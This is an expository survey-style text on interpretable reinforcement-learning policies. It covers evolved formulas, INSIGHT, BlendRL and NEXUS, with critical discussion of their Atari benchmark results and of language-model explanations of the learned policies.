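The policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, and pushes harder the faster the car goes. In a game such as Pong, where the agent chooses among a few separate actions, each action has its own formula that gives it a score. The agent either takes the highest-scoring action or uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

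Good formulas are hard to find for much the same reason as good decision trees. Gradient descent can adjust a formula's constants gradually, but the choice between adding two variables and dividing them is discrete. When the input is images, researchers also have to decide whether to fix the visual features before the search or train them along with the formula.

### Evolving a formula

Genetic programming keeps a population of formulas, scores them, and builds the next generation mostly from the best ones. It swaps parts between two formulas (crossover) and changes constants at random (mutation). For example, crossing "2 · angle + position" with "velocity − 5 · tip velocity" could give

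2 · angle + 5 · tip velocity

which is a reasonable policy for Cart-Pole, along with "velocity − position", which probably isn't.

Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, developed their method with machines such as gas and wind turbines in mind. Engineers are more likely to accept a controller they can read. Trying out bad policies on a real turbine is too costly, so the method uses recorded data to train neural networks that predict the next state and the reward. It then scores each formula by running it in this learned model. For Mountain Car and Cart-Pole, 10,000 recorded steps of random actions were enough.

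Hein and colleagues gave every symbol a complexity to keep the formulas short. Variables, constants, addition, subtraction and multiplication count 1 each, a division counts 2, and an "if" counts 5. The method returns the best formula at each level of complexity, so an engineer can weigh performance against complexity. The formula "force = velocity" has a complexity of 1, while the neural policy in the same experiment would have 1,581. This short formula gets the car to the top of the hill, though more slowly than longer ones. In the learned model, formulas of complexity 5 or more had a median penalty of 41.8, close to the network's 41.0.

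In Cart-Pole, the network did slightly better than the formulas when tested in the learned model. When Hein and colleagues tested the policies on the true physics, however, the median formula of complexity 11 or more beat the network. They suspect that the network exploited errors in the learned model, which a short formula is less able to do. The formulas from the ten runs also agreed in their variables and in the ratios between their coefficients.

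Hein and colleagues also tried evolving formulas to imitate the network's actions. This worked almost as well in Mountain Car, but in Cart-Pole the imitations did worse at nearly every level of complexity and varied more from run to run. Distilled trees have the same weakness, because a small error in copying an action can greatly reduce the reward.

### Programs evolved on raw pixels

Genetic programming can also work directly from pixels. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) gave their programs three matrices of red, green and blue pixel values. Each program could use up to 40 operations, such as the average, standard deviation or skewness of a whole matrix, but many used only a few.

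In Kung-Fu Master, the evolved programs averaged 57,400 points, compared with 22,736 for a human tester and 40,835 for the best deep agent in the comparison. The program that Wilson and colleagues describe alternates between a crouching punch and a sideways step, and usually picks the punch because of the average brightness of one colour. One Centipede program doesn't use the screen and always moves down and left while firing, which takes the player to a safe corner. Later Centipede programs dodge nearby enemies, then return to the corner.

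Wilson and colleagues find such simplicity "disconcerting", but it shows why readable policies are useful. Anyone who reads the Centipede program can see that the agent has not learned to aim, which they could not tell from the score alone.

The programs that do respond to the image are harder to understand. A Boxing program learned to trap its opponent against the ropes, but it uses the skewness of a colour matrix, which has no obvious meaning in the game. The method also often failed in games where success depends on precise positions. In Breakout it averaged 13.2 points, compared with 31.8 for the human and up to 767 for deep agents.

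### Generating formulas with a neural network

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep Symbolic Policy, which replaces random crossover with a recurrent neural network that generates formulas one symbol at a time. The method runs each formula as a policy and trains the network on the results. The training is "risk-seeking", meaning it rewards the network for its best formulas and ignores how bad the others are. This is suitable because users need only one good formula.

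When an action has several parts, such as the torques of several motors, the number of combinations of formulas grows rapidly. Deep Symbolic Policy therefore starts with a trained neural policy that controls every part. It finds a formula for one part while the network controls the rest, fixes that formula, and moves on to the next part until formulas control every part. Across eight control tasks, the resulting formulas had a better average rank and average score than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

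These tasks supply a handful of physical measurements as input. For Cart-Pole, the method found the force

10.03 · pole angle + 0.45 · tip velocity

For images, something else has to supply the variables.

### Formulas over fixed objects

DiffSES gets its variables from SPACE, the object detector that learns from unlabelled frames. In *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022) trained SPACE first and then kept it fixed. The detector supplies the position and velocity of up to 16 objects, for a total of 64 variables.

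The search then has three stages. First, an ordinary PPO network learns to play from pixels. Next, genetic programming fits one formula per action to 2,000 examples of the network's behaviour. Finally, the method replaces the network's actions with formulas one at a time, much as Deep Symbolic Policy does, and keeps evolving each formula according to its reward in the game. Gradient descent tunes the constants in a fifth of the changes during this last stage. The full method scored 20.2, compared with 12.2 without gradient descent and 6.4 without guidance from the network.

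Zheng and colleagues suggest what part of a Pong formula might look like:

ball's height + c · ball's vertical velocity · (paddle's x − ball's x)

If the constant c converts horizontal distance into time, this expression gives the ball's height when it reaches the paddle's column. In the Pong frame used earlier, the ball is 43 pixels from that column and moves 4 pixels sideways per frame, so c is 1/4. The formula gives 122 + 3 · 43/4, or about 154. A paddle that follows it moves toward the height where the ball will arrive, while the simple rule below(ball, paddle) only moves the paddle toward the ball's current height. Zheng and colleagues offer the expression as an illustration and do not claim to have found it in a trained policy.

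The formulas did about as well as their teachers in four games, scoring higher in two and lower in two. They also transferred better when Zheng and colleagues trained policies on Adventure Island 3 and tested them on the earlier Adventure Island 2. The PPO teacher's score fell from 3,000 to 50, but the formula's fell only from 3,250 to 1,950, even though the detector was much less precise on the earlier game.

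A fixed detector still limits the policy. In the game Circus Charlie, SPACE split one flaming ring into four objects, and the formula had to use one of the fragments. In Adventure Island 3, formulas trained with a half-trained detector earned 2,271 points instead of 3,250. SPACE gets no signal about which objects matter for the score, so it may describe a cloud precisely and miss a bullet. Training it with the policy would provide this signal, but SPACE is slow. A policy that uses it takes about 50 milliseconds per frame, compared with 2 for an ordinary deep agent.

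### How INSIGHT learns objects and formulas

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes INSIGHT, which replaces the slow detector with a small network that can keep learning while the agent plays.

INSIGHT first labels frames without human help. A neural agent trains on the game for 10 million steps, and INSIGHT records 10,000 successive frames near the end of training. A general segmentation model, FastSAM, outlines the objects in every tenth frame, and a tracking model, DeAot, follows them through the others. The resulting dataset gives each object's position, width and height in each frame and marks when the object is absent.

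Luo and colleagues checked these labels against OCAtari's. The F-score was 97.5% in Pong and 86.5% in Space Invaders, but only 46.5% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Ms. Pac-Man, the models found 98% of the objects OCAtari lists, but only 31% of their detections were on that list. The formula can ignore objects it doesn't need, which makes the extra detections less of a problem.

A small convolutional network then learns to reproduce the labels from the last four greyscale frames. For each object, it predicts whether the object is present, how large it is and where it is. Training gives more weight to rare objects, because otherwise the network could do well without ever predicting an object that appears in few frames, such as a torpedo. INSIGHT allows for 256 objects, each with two coordinates in four frames, so the policy receives up to 2,048 numbers. It hides the coordinates of objects that the network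 predicts are absent.

The policy is an equation learner, a type of neural network that people can write out as a formula. An ordinary network applies the same simple function in every unit. The units of an equation learner instead square a number, cube it, pass it on unchanged, output a constant, or add or multiply two numbers. With 2,048 inputs the written formula would be enormous, so training penalises every weight w that is not zero:

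sparsity penalty = Σ √|w|

with a smoother version for weights below 0.05. A single weight of 1 costs 1, while two weights of 0.5 cost 1.41 together. Training therefore favours a few large weights over many small ones, and terms whose weights shrink to almost nothing drop out of the formula.

A toy version for Pong shows how such a policy acts. INSIGHT scales coordinates to between 0 and 1, with heights again increasing downwards. Suppose training leaves only these terms:

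score(down) = 2 · (ball's height − paddle's height)

score(up) = 2 · (paddle's height − ball's height)

score(stay) = 0

In the Pong frame used earlier, the ball is 22 pixels lower than the paddle on a screen 210 pixels high, a difference of 0.105. The scores are then 0.21, −0.21 and 0. INSIGHT multiplies scores by 10 before the softmax, which gives

down 88%, stay 11%, up 1%

Since the input covers four frames, a formula can also include velocity, as the difference between the ball's heights in two successive frames.

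A formula with poor initial weights would explore the game badly, and the sparsity penalty makes this worse. INSIGHT therefore trains a second policy, the neural actor, to play the game during training. It is an ordinary network that uses the detector's internal features instead of coordinates. The actor learns from reward with PPO, while the formula learns to imitate the actor. After training, the formula chooses the actions alone. *S-REINFORCE*, a method from 2023, also fits formulas to a neural policy's action probabilities during training.

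### How reward changes the object positions

INSIGHT trains all of these parts on a combined loss:

loss = PPO loss + imitation loss + 0.001 · sparsity penalty + 2 · object loss

The PPO loss trains the neural actor. The imitation loss is the cross-entropy between the two policies, which is smallest when the formula gives each action the same probability as the neural actor does. The object loss measures errors in existence, position and size on the labelled frames. PPO normally makes several passes over each batch of experience. INSIGHT applies the other three terms only in the last pass because applying them in every pass made results worse.

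Reward can influence the estimated object positions through the imitation loss. Suppose the neural actor has learned from reward to move down in some state, but the formula favours staying because the detector places the ball too high. Training can reduce the imitation loss by changing the formula's weights or by lowering the ball's estimated position. This corrects only the positions of objects in the formula, so reward should improve those positions in particular.

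But the imitation loss would also fall if the detector moved a correct position estimate to a wrong place that happened to produce the right action. The coordinate would then leak information, as a concept in a bottleneck model can. Only the object loss counteracts this, and it covers only the labelled frames. SCoBots avoid the risk by training the object extractor separately, but then the reward can't help improve the extractor.

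### Scores in Atari games and driving

Luo and colleagues trained INSIGHT for 10 million steps on each of nine Atari games. The main comparison is with a neural agent that has the same architecture but never saw the labelled frames. Another network chose its actions from the predicted coordinates instead of the internal features. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over three runs:

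| Game | INSIGHT | Neural agent | Network on coordinates | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 ± 0.1 | 20.4 ± 0.6 | 19.8 ± 0 | 9.3 |
| Beam Rider | 3,828 ± 261 | 3,868 ± 204 | 1,614 ± 80 | 5,775 |
| Enduro | 844 ± 214 | 677 ± 730 | 934 ± 4 | 310 |
| Qbert | 16,979 ± 1,936 | 17,879 ± 1,857 | 13,269 ± 1,024 | 13,455 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 ± 141 | 1,185 ± 138 | 718 ± 15 | 1,652 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 ± 728 | 1,805 ± 20 | 1,411 ± 338 | 20,182 |
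| Breakout | 410 ± 11 | 260 ± 184 | 357 ± 29 | 31.8 |
| Freeway | 32.7 ± 0.1 | 28.7 ± 5.3 | 32.4 ± 0.1 | 29.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 ± 320 | 2,737 ± 562 | 2,257 ± 145 | 15,693 |

INSIGHT has the higher average in seven games and the neural agent in two, but with only three runs each, this is better evidence of a tie than of a win. Seaquest is the only game where the difference exceeds the larger of the two standard deviations, and a single lucky run could account for much of it. The neural agent's low average in Breakout probably reflects one or more failed runs, since CleanRL, a public implementation of the same kind of agent, scored 388 there. A tie is still a strong result for a formula, and INSIGHT, unlike SCoBots, plays from the same pixels as the neural agent.

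INSIGHT's labelled frames came from a neural agent that had already trained for 10 million steps, so the whole procedure uses about twice as much gameplay as the comparison suggests.

INSIGHT outscored the network on coordinates in eight of nine games, although INSIGHT's formula also receives only coordinates. Its advantage therefore can't come from using a formula. Luo and colleagues credit the neural actor's better exploration, which is a likely reason, but leakage into the coordinates is also possible.

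The labels also matter. Luo and colleagues trained neural policies on Pong for 3 million steps. The policy that used coordinates from INSIGHT's detector won by 19.7 points, while the one that used coordinates from plain SPACE lost by 20.6.

Luo and colleagues also tested INSIGHT in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The table shows the success rates:

| Training steps | INSIGHT | Neural agent | Network on coordinates |
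|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.37 ± 0.21 | 0.17 ± 0.12 | 0.07 ± 0.05 |
| 2 million | 0.42 ± 0.13 | 0.19 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.14 |
| 5 million | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.49 ± 0.11 | 0.41 ± 0.12 |

INSIGHT leads at every stage, so it probably learns faster here, but its final lead of 0.14 is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

### An uneven contest with other readable policies

INSIGHT's lead over earlier readable policies looks much larger. The table covers the six games for which Luo and colleagues had NUDGE scores. The scores for evolved programs come from Wilson and colleagues, who reported 57 for Enduro, though Luo and colleagues list that score as 2.

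| Game | INSIGHT | Evolved programs | Deep Symbolic Policy | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20 | −1 | −7.2 |
| Enduro | 844 | 57 | 41 | 2.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,001 | 223 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 724 | 193 | 0 |
| Breakout | 410 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.2 | 21.5 | 21.4 |

NUDGE's code had no rule templates for most of these games, so Luo and colleagues adapted the one for Asterix, a game about collecting some objects and avoiding others. The adapted template may not be able to express that the paddle should follow the ball. The three-line rule for Pong would almost certainly have beaten −7.2, so this score isn't evidence that logic rules work badly for Pong.

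The other baselines have problems too. Deep Symbolic Policy was not designed for images, so it had to use coordinates from INSIGHT's pre-trained detector. The published code for DiffSES was incomplete, so Luo and colleagues could use only the two scores in its paper, 20.2 in Pong and 792 in Space Invaders. The evolved programs came from experiments with a different training budget. The comparison with the neural agent is therefore much more informative than the comparison with the readable methods.

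### Freezing the features

Luo and colleagues tested whether refining the detector helps by freezing it after its initial training and letting only the policies learn. Scores fell in all five games of their main analysis. Skipping the detector's initial training lowered scores in four of the five games, and training the formula directly on reward, without the neural actor, lowered them in three.

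They also measured how far the predicted positions were from the labels. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the screen's width or height, first for all objects and then for those that appear in the formula:

| Game | All objects, frozen | All objects, INSIGHT | Formula's objects, frozen | Formula's objects, INSIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Beam Rider | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
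| Enduro | 12.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Space Invaders | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Freeway | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Qbert | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Seaquest | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | 4.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6.5 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

With training on reward, the error for the objects used in the formula fell in eight of nine games, while the error for all objects rose in seven. This fits the idea that the detector gives up some accuracy on unimportant objects to locate the important ones better.

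The refined version of INSIGHT may have a lower error partly because its formula uses objects that are easier to locate. Each version learns its own formula, and the error figures seem to cover only the objects in that formula.

Breakout is a clear exception. The error for the formula's objects more than doubled, to 5.4% of the screen, yet INSIGHT scored 410. That error is about 11 pixels vertically, several times the height of the ball. The formula may still work with a constant offset, or the coordinates may have come to encode something other than position. Luo and colleagues did not test for leakage, so it is hard to say which. Either way, a reader who takes "ball's height" literally in the Breakout formula could be misled.

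### A formula with a hundred terms

The actual Pong policy is much longer than the toy version. The formula that Luo and colleagues print has two scores for each action and around 100 terms in total. One of the six scores has 22 terms, such as −0.76 · (paddle's height three frames ago) · (opponent's height one frame ago). These terms cover both paddles and the ball in up to four frames, and none of the ball's coefficients is larger than about 0.15.

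This policy is intrinsically interpretable in the sense that the formula chooses the actions and every variable has a name. But it is barely simulatable, since working out one action by hand would take several minutes with a calculator, and reading the formula gives little idea of how the agent plays. Many terms also nearly repeat each other, because a paddle's height in one frame is close to its height in the next. A large positive weight on one frame and a large negative weight on the next may mostly cancel out, so the size of a single coefficient is a poor guide to its importance.

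Zheng and colleagues saw the same tendency in DiffSES, whose formulas became less interpretable as games got harder or scores improved. INSIGHT's penalty makes the formula much smaller than a network, but the formula for Pong was still long.

### Asking GPT-4 to explain the formula

Luo and colleagues therefore used GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to translate the formulas into plain English. When they gave it only the equations, its output described the policy as complex and involving non-linear combinations of variables.

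GPT-4 gave more useful answers when the task was split into steps. The prompt first describes the game, the actions, the coordinate system and the meaning of each variable. GPT-4 then analyses how the variables affect each action's score and how the scores affect the probabilities, before summarising when the agent chooses each action. The prompt tells GPT-4 to base its conclusions on the formula and not just on its knowledge of Pong. To explain a single decision, GPT-4 also receives the current value of every variable and the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to that variable, which measures how sensitive the decision is to a small change in it.

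The explanations correctly identified several influential variables. They also indicated that one decision to move up was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, which a player might not expect.

Some statements were doubtful or wrong. GPT-4 wrote that the agent is less likely to choose "up" when its own paddle is moving up. This is true of one part of the formula, but Luo and colleagues found it hard to tell whether another part raises or lowers that likelihood. In another case, GPT-4 got the motion of the agent's paddle wrong, probably because of a detector error. One printed prompt shows how this can happen. It places the agent's paddle at the bottom of the screen in three frames and at the top in the fourth, which is impossible in a single step. Given such positions, a language model can follow the formula correctly and still describe the paddle's motion wrongly.

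Luo and colleagues present examples and leave a quantitative evaluation for future work, so it is unknown how often the explanations are right or whether they help people predict what the agent will do. This matters because the explanations are post hoc, and someone who needs one because the formula is too hard to read will struggle to notice its errors. An expert can at least check the explanation against the formula, which is impossible when a network chooses the actions.

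Later work has made such explanations more reliable and tested them on people, though for other kinds of policies. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils the behaviour of an agent whose inner workings are hidden into a decision tree. For a given state, the language model receives only the few tests along the path that led to the action. Its explanations contained far fewer invented statements than when the state was described in other ways. A path of five tests is also much easier to put into words than a hundred-term formula, so this approach might work well for policies in which the tree itself chooses the actions.

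SySLLM, the method in *From Actions to Words* (2025), summarises a whole policy by turning an agent's experience into text and having a language model describe the main patterns of behaviour. In a large user study, participants preferred these summaries to video clips of important moments, and were at least as good at identifying agents from the summaries as from the clips. INSIGHT's explanations have had no comparable test. Unlike a formula, a summary based on behaviour can describe only situations that came up while the agent was playing.

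## Combining readable rules with neural skills

An Atari agent chooses a joystick movement many times a second. When rules make all of these choices, there are soon too many of them to read at a glance, even if each one is clear. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, print a NUDGE policy for Seaquest, in which logic rules choose every movement. It has 16 rules, and six of them deal only with aiming and firing. One of these is

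fire left ← enemy visible, enemy at the same depth, agent facing left, agent to the right of the enemy

Adding rules does not always help, because some reactions have no convenient predicate. Two of the rules for dodging are

move up ← enemy visible, enemy close, enemy at the same depth

move down ← enemy visible, enemy close, enemy at the same depth

Their conditions are identical because none of the policy's predicates describes which direction is safer. The safer direction depends on where the other enemies are and how fast they move, which a neural network can learn from the screen. BlendRL therefore runs a network alongside the rules, while a newer method, NEXUS, uses rules to choose among several networks.

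### BlendRL's two policies

BlendRL, the method of Shindo and colleagues, has a logic policy that receives an object list and a convolutional network that receives pixels. Each gives a probability for every action, and a blending function mixes the two:

π(s) = β · π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) · π_logic(objects)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. If the network gives "up" a probability of 10%, the logic policy gives it 70%, and β is 0.8, the agent moves up with a probability of 0.8 · 0.10 + 0.2 · 0.70, or 22%.

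The blending function can be a network too, but in the main experiments it is a set of weighted rules. These are the rules for Kangaroo:

0.78: neural ← monkey close

0.51: neural ← coconut close

0.11: logic ← nothing around the player

The logic policy for this game directs the agent to the nearest ladder and then up it. The agent follows these readable rules as it climbs toward the captive joey. When a monkey or coconut comes near, the neural network mostly controls how the agent dodges or punches.

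The learned weights can reveal things that the rules alone do not. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, and it can carry up to six divers. The blending rules are

0.98: neural ← enemy close

0.74: neural ← missile close

0.02: logic ← diver visible

0.02: logic ← oxygen low

1.00: logic ← six divers on board

The rule for low oxygen has almost no weight, so the network dominates whenever a shark is close, even if the submarine is about to run out of air. The six action rules have nearly equal weights, between 0.21 and 0.24. If the oxygen is low and a diver is below the submarine, the logic policy therefore weights going down about as heavily as going up.

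### Who writes BlendRL's rules

Shindo and colleagues say that having GPT-4o generate the rules removes the need for an expert, but the prompts in their appendix suggest that GPT-4o played a smaller role. The prompt for the Kangaroo blending rules already states in English that the agent should use the neural policy when a monkey or coconut is close and the logic policy when nothing is around. GPT-4o only had to translate this into logical notation. The prompts for the action rules similarly contain about one English sentence per rule. GPT-4o did more for the predicates, since it also wrote the Python functions that compute them.

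People still supply the strategy, though they can now do so in English. GPT-4o's translation of the strategy into rules depended on the examples in its prompt. With five good rules from another game, it produced the intended action rules in all ten attempts for each game. With one poor example, it succeeded in one of ten attempts for Seaquest, and with no examples it never succeeded in any game.

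Shindo and colleagues deliberately wrote action rules that do not cover punching monkeys, shooting sharks or jumping over barrels, so the network has to discover these skills.

### Training both policies together

PPO trains the rule weights, the network and the blending function at the same time. The critic is a mixture as well:

V(s) = β · V_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) · V_objects(objects)

Joint training could easily end with one policy doing everything. If the network improves faster at first, β moves towards 1, and the logic policy then has little influence on the actions and learns little from them. BlendRL counters this by adding a small reward for the entropy of the blend:

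−β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

This is 0.69 when β is 0.5 and falls to 0 when either policy has full control. The drawback is that an even blend is the hardest to interpret, since neither policy alone accounts for the action.

When Shindo and colleagues replaced the readable blending rules with a neural blending function, the average return fell from 186 to 92 in Kangaroo and from 40 to 18 in Seaquest. These returns appear to be on a different scale from the game scores below. In Seaquest, the network's share of control grew during training, as the agent survived long enough to meet more enemies.

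### BlendRL's scores

Shindo and colleagues tested BlendRL on Kangaroo, Seaquest and Donkey Kong, where the player climbs ladders to reach a princess while barrels roll down. Their table of raw scores includes these:

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2,696 | 2,794 | 253 |
| PPO | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
| NUDGE | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| SCoBots | 4,050 | 2,411 | 427 |
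| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| Human reference | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |

BlendRL has the highest score of any agent in all three games, but the table probably exaggerates its performance in Seaquest because the human score for that game looks like a typing error. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists the same random and human scores for Kangaroo and the same random score for Seaquest, but its human score for Seaquest is 40,425.8. With that figure, BlendRL's human-normalised score is about 10%, not the reported 94.7%. The other agents' normalised scores shrink too, so the ranking stays the same.

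A bigger problem is that the Kangaroo comparison probably mixes two versions of the game. Shindo and colleagues list changes they made for their experiments: no falling coconuts, random starting positions, and a first level that repeats. The scores for PPO and SCoBots are identical to those in the SCoBots paper, so those agents probably played the ordinary game. When Emunds and colleagues later ran BlendRL on their own version of Kangaroo, it scored only 1,956.

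NUDGE's low score in Seaquest is also partly a result of the experimental setup. Shindo and colleagues gave NUDGE the same rules as BlendRL, and without a neural network to make up for the missing rules, it could not shoot.

They also tested trained agents on simplified games from the HackAtari benchmark, with enemies or barrels removed, and on a Kangaroo level with relocated ladders. PPO scored 0 in all three games. BlendRL averaged 187 in Kangaroo (standard deviation 120), 113 in Seaquest (106) and 263 in Donkey Kong (124). The rules evidently help when the enemies are gone, but the scores vary too much for that help to be reliable.

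BlendRL did much worse when the researchers randomly removed objects from its object list during testing. The blending rules use this list too, so if a monkey is missing from it, the logic policy may stay in control when the agent needs to dodge.

A reader can always see how much each policy contributes to an action. But near an enemy, where mistakes do the most harm, the network largely determines the action, and the only explanation BlendRL provides is a map of the important pixels. BlendRL's policy is therefore intrinsically interpretable only in some states.

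### Rules above the skills

The alternative is to let a network make all the movements but give it a readable goal. A skill is a lower-level policy trained for one subgoal, such as collecting a diver, and a meta-policy chooses which skill is active. In Montezuma's Revenge, the upper level of Ma and colleagues' two-level agent chose subtasks for a neural controller, but people had to define the six locations these subtasks referred to.

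Researchers have since used language models for much of this work. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) described five skills for the dungeon game NetHack in plain English, such as finding a staircase down or trading with shopkeepers. A language model judged which of two game situations fitted a skill better, and a reward network learned from many such judgements. A larger language model then wrote Python code that chooses which skill to use. Without further training, the agent reached the Gnomish Mines, a region of the dungeon, in 46% of games. A PPO agent trained for that task, with the game score as an extra reward, reached it in 3%. The code that chooses the skills is readable, but the skills and the rewards that define them are neural networks.

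NEXUS makes the rewards readable too. Emunds and colleagues gave GPT-4o the game's manual and a description of the object list, then asked for a short list of skills and a reward function for each. After people had revised the answers, Seaquest had three skills:

| Skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fight enemies | +1 when the score rises, −1 when the agent loses a life |
| Rescue divers | given when the count of collected divers rises |
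| Surface | +0.1 when the oxygen refills |

Each skill has its own Q-network, and all of them learn from the same games. If the submarine happens to pick up a diver while the fighting skill is active, the rescue skill still receives its reward and learns from that step. This is possible because Q-learning can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Skill n moves its estimates towards the target

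target_n = r_n + γ [λ · next step's target_n + (1 − λ) · max Q_n(s′, a′)]

With λ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. For the Atari games, λ is 0.5 or 0.65, so the target also includes rewards from later steps, when a different skill may have been in control. A skill's estimates therefore depend somewhat on what the other skills do.

Extra rewards alone did not produce the same behaviour. Emunds and colleagues also trained single networks on the skill rewards, either adding the rewards together or using the rules to select which one applied at each step. These agents learned one or two of the skills but could not coordinate them, and they scored far below NEXUS.

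### Three ways to choose a skill

NEXUS chooses a skill at every time step. In its neural version, another Q-network, trained on the game score, estimates the return from each skill, and NEXUS picks the skill with the highest estimate. The skills in this version have readable goals, but people can't read the reason for choosing a particular skill.

The symbolic version replaces the Q-network with an ordered list of rules. For Seaquest, they are:

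1. If the oxygen is low or the submarine is full of divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

"Low" means an oxygen level below 10, and "close" means within 40 pixels. Suppose the oxygen level is 8, a shark is 30 pixels away and a diver is in view. The first rule applies, so the surfacing skill is active and its network picks the joystick movement. With an oxygen level of 50, the agent would fight the shark first and then go for the diver.

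A fixed order can be too rigid, since it may be better to grab a diver before dealing with a shark that is close but moving away. The neuro-symbolic version therefore uses rules only to limit the choice. Each skill n has a condition c_n(s), which is 1 if the rules allow the skill in state s and 0 if they do not. The agent picks

the skill n with the highest Q_meta(s, n), among those with c_n(s) = 1

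The program sets the value of every forbidden skill to minus infinity. In Seaquest, it always allows fighting. It allows rescuing when a diver is available, and surfacing when the oxygen is low or the submarine is full.

In the same state, with an oxygen level of 8, all three skills are now allowed. If the estimates (made up for illustration) are 4.1 for fighting, 3.2 for rescuing and 3.9 for surfacing, the agent fights. The rules permit surfacing when oxygen is low but do not require it, so a reader cannot tell from the rules alone that the submarine will come up for air.

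The network makes a large share of these decisions. Emunds and colleagues report that the rescue skill was active in about 20% of all steps, or 30% of the steps where it was allowed, which means it was allowed in about two-thirds of all steps. Fighting is always allowed, so the network had at least two skills to choose from in those steps. When the researchers replaced its choice with a random one among the allowed skills, performance dropped notably in both Atari games, with the larger drop in Seaquest.

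### Counting rules and checks

Emunds and colleagues compare the size of the NEXUS meta-policies with NUDGE's policy for Seaquest:

| Policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The figure of 23.56 assumes that NUDGE's policy is an ordered list, that a decision is equally likely to end at any of the 16 rules, and that the reader checks every condition of each rule that fails. This gives 377 checks over 16 outcomes. A reader who stopped checking each failing rule at its first false condition could need as few as 10.4 checks on average. But NUDGE as originally designed weighs all its rules at once, so working out its exact action probabilities requires all 46 conditions.

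The four possible paths through the symbolic NEXUS rules take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, an average of 3. The one-check path applies when oxygen is low, which is probably less common than the other cases, so the average during play is likely somewhat higher.

NEXUS's rules are much shorter under any of these assumptions, but they also determine less of what the submarine does. A reader who works through NUDGE's rules knows which way the submarine will move. If the third check in NEXUS finds an enemy close by, the reader knows the submarine will fight, but a neural network determines how it moves. The neuro-symbolic version also ranks as the simplest of all, because the measure ignores the network that makes its final choice. By Lipton's standard of simulatability, the symbolic version is clearly easier to follow.

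### Scores, goals and missing enemies

Emunds and colleagues trained NEXUS with six random seeds per experiment. They used Seaquest and Kangaroo from the reimplemented Atari games that *JAXtari* (2026) describes. These versions supply object lists directly and let researchers edit a game's rules in its source code. They also used Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. The main deep agents in the comparison, which also received object lists, were PPO and PQN, a variant of DQN that plays many copies of a game in parallel.

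Besides the score, the researchers measured progress towards the goals in the games' manuals. For Seaquest they counted the divers collected, and for Kangaroo they measured how far the agent climbed towards the joey, where 100% presumably means finishing the first level. They then removed all threats from the games and tested the same agents without retraining. Each cell gives the average in the normal game, followed by the average without threats:

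| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Kangaroo score | Level progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 → 0 | 6.7 → 4.7 | 550 → 150 | 33 → 33 |
| PQN | 1,361 → 0 | 4.8 → 4.0 | 950 → 339 | 47 → 41 |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 → 0 | 9.2 → 6.7 | 1,889 → 551 | 71 → 59 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 → 9,417 | 12.4 → 41.0 | 1,030 → 449 | 84 → 52 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 → 2,483 | 10.8 → 15.3 | 909 → 675 | 86 → 72 |
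| NUDGE | 47 → 113 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 1,522 → 1,967 | 110 → 102 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 → 24,756 | 15.8 → 55.6 | 1,956 → 1,944 | 102 → 118 |

In Seaquest, all versions of NEXUS did better than the deep agents on both measures. PPO and PQN mostly learned to shoot, which earns points quickly. When there is nothing left to shoot, the only points are presumably for surfacing with a full load of six divers, and PPO, PQN and the neural version of NEXUS earned none of these points. The neural version had the same skills as the other versions of NEXUS, so the rules seem to have kept the symbolic version useful. They almost always gave it a reason to rescue divers or surface once the sharks were gone. The neuro-symbolic version improved much less, perhaps because its Q-network had learned the value of each skill in a sea full of enemies.

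The results on Kangaroo give weaker support. The symbolic and neuro-symbolic versions scored about the same as PQN but climbed much further. The symbolic version's progress fell from 84% to 52% when threats were removed, which suggests it is not very robust.

The older readable methods often did better than NEXUS. Both NUDGE and BlendRL climbed further in Kangaroo, with and without threats, and BlendRL collected more divers in Seaquest. However, BlendRL's score of 24,756 has a standard deviation of 29,438, compared with 4,363 for the symbolic NEXUS agent's score of 9,417. Emunds and colleagues attribute the older methods' results in the simplified games largely to detailed rules that take a lot of work to write. They see a tradeoff between readable goals, manual labour and performance.

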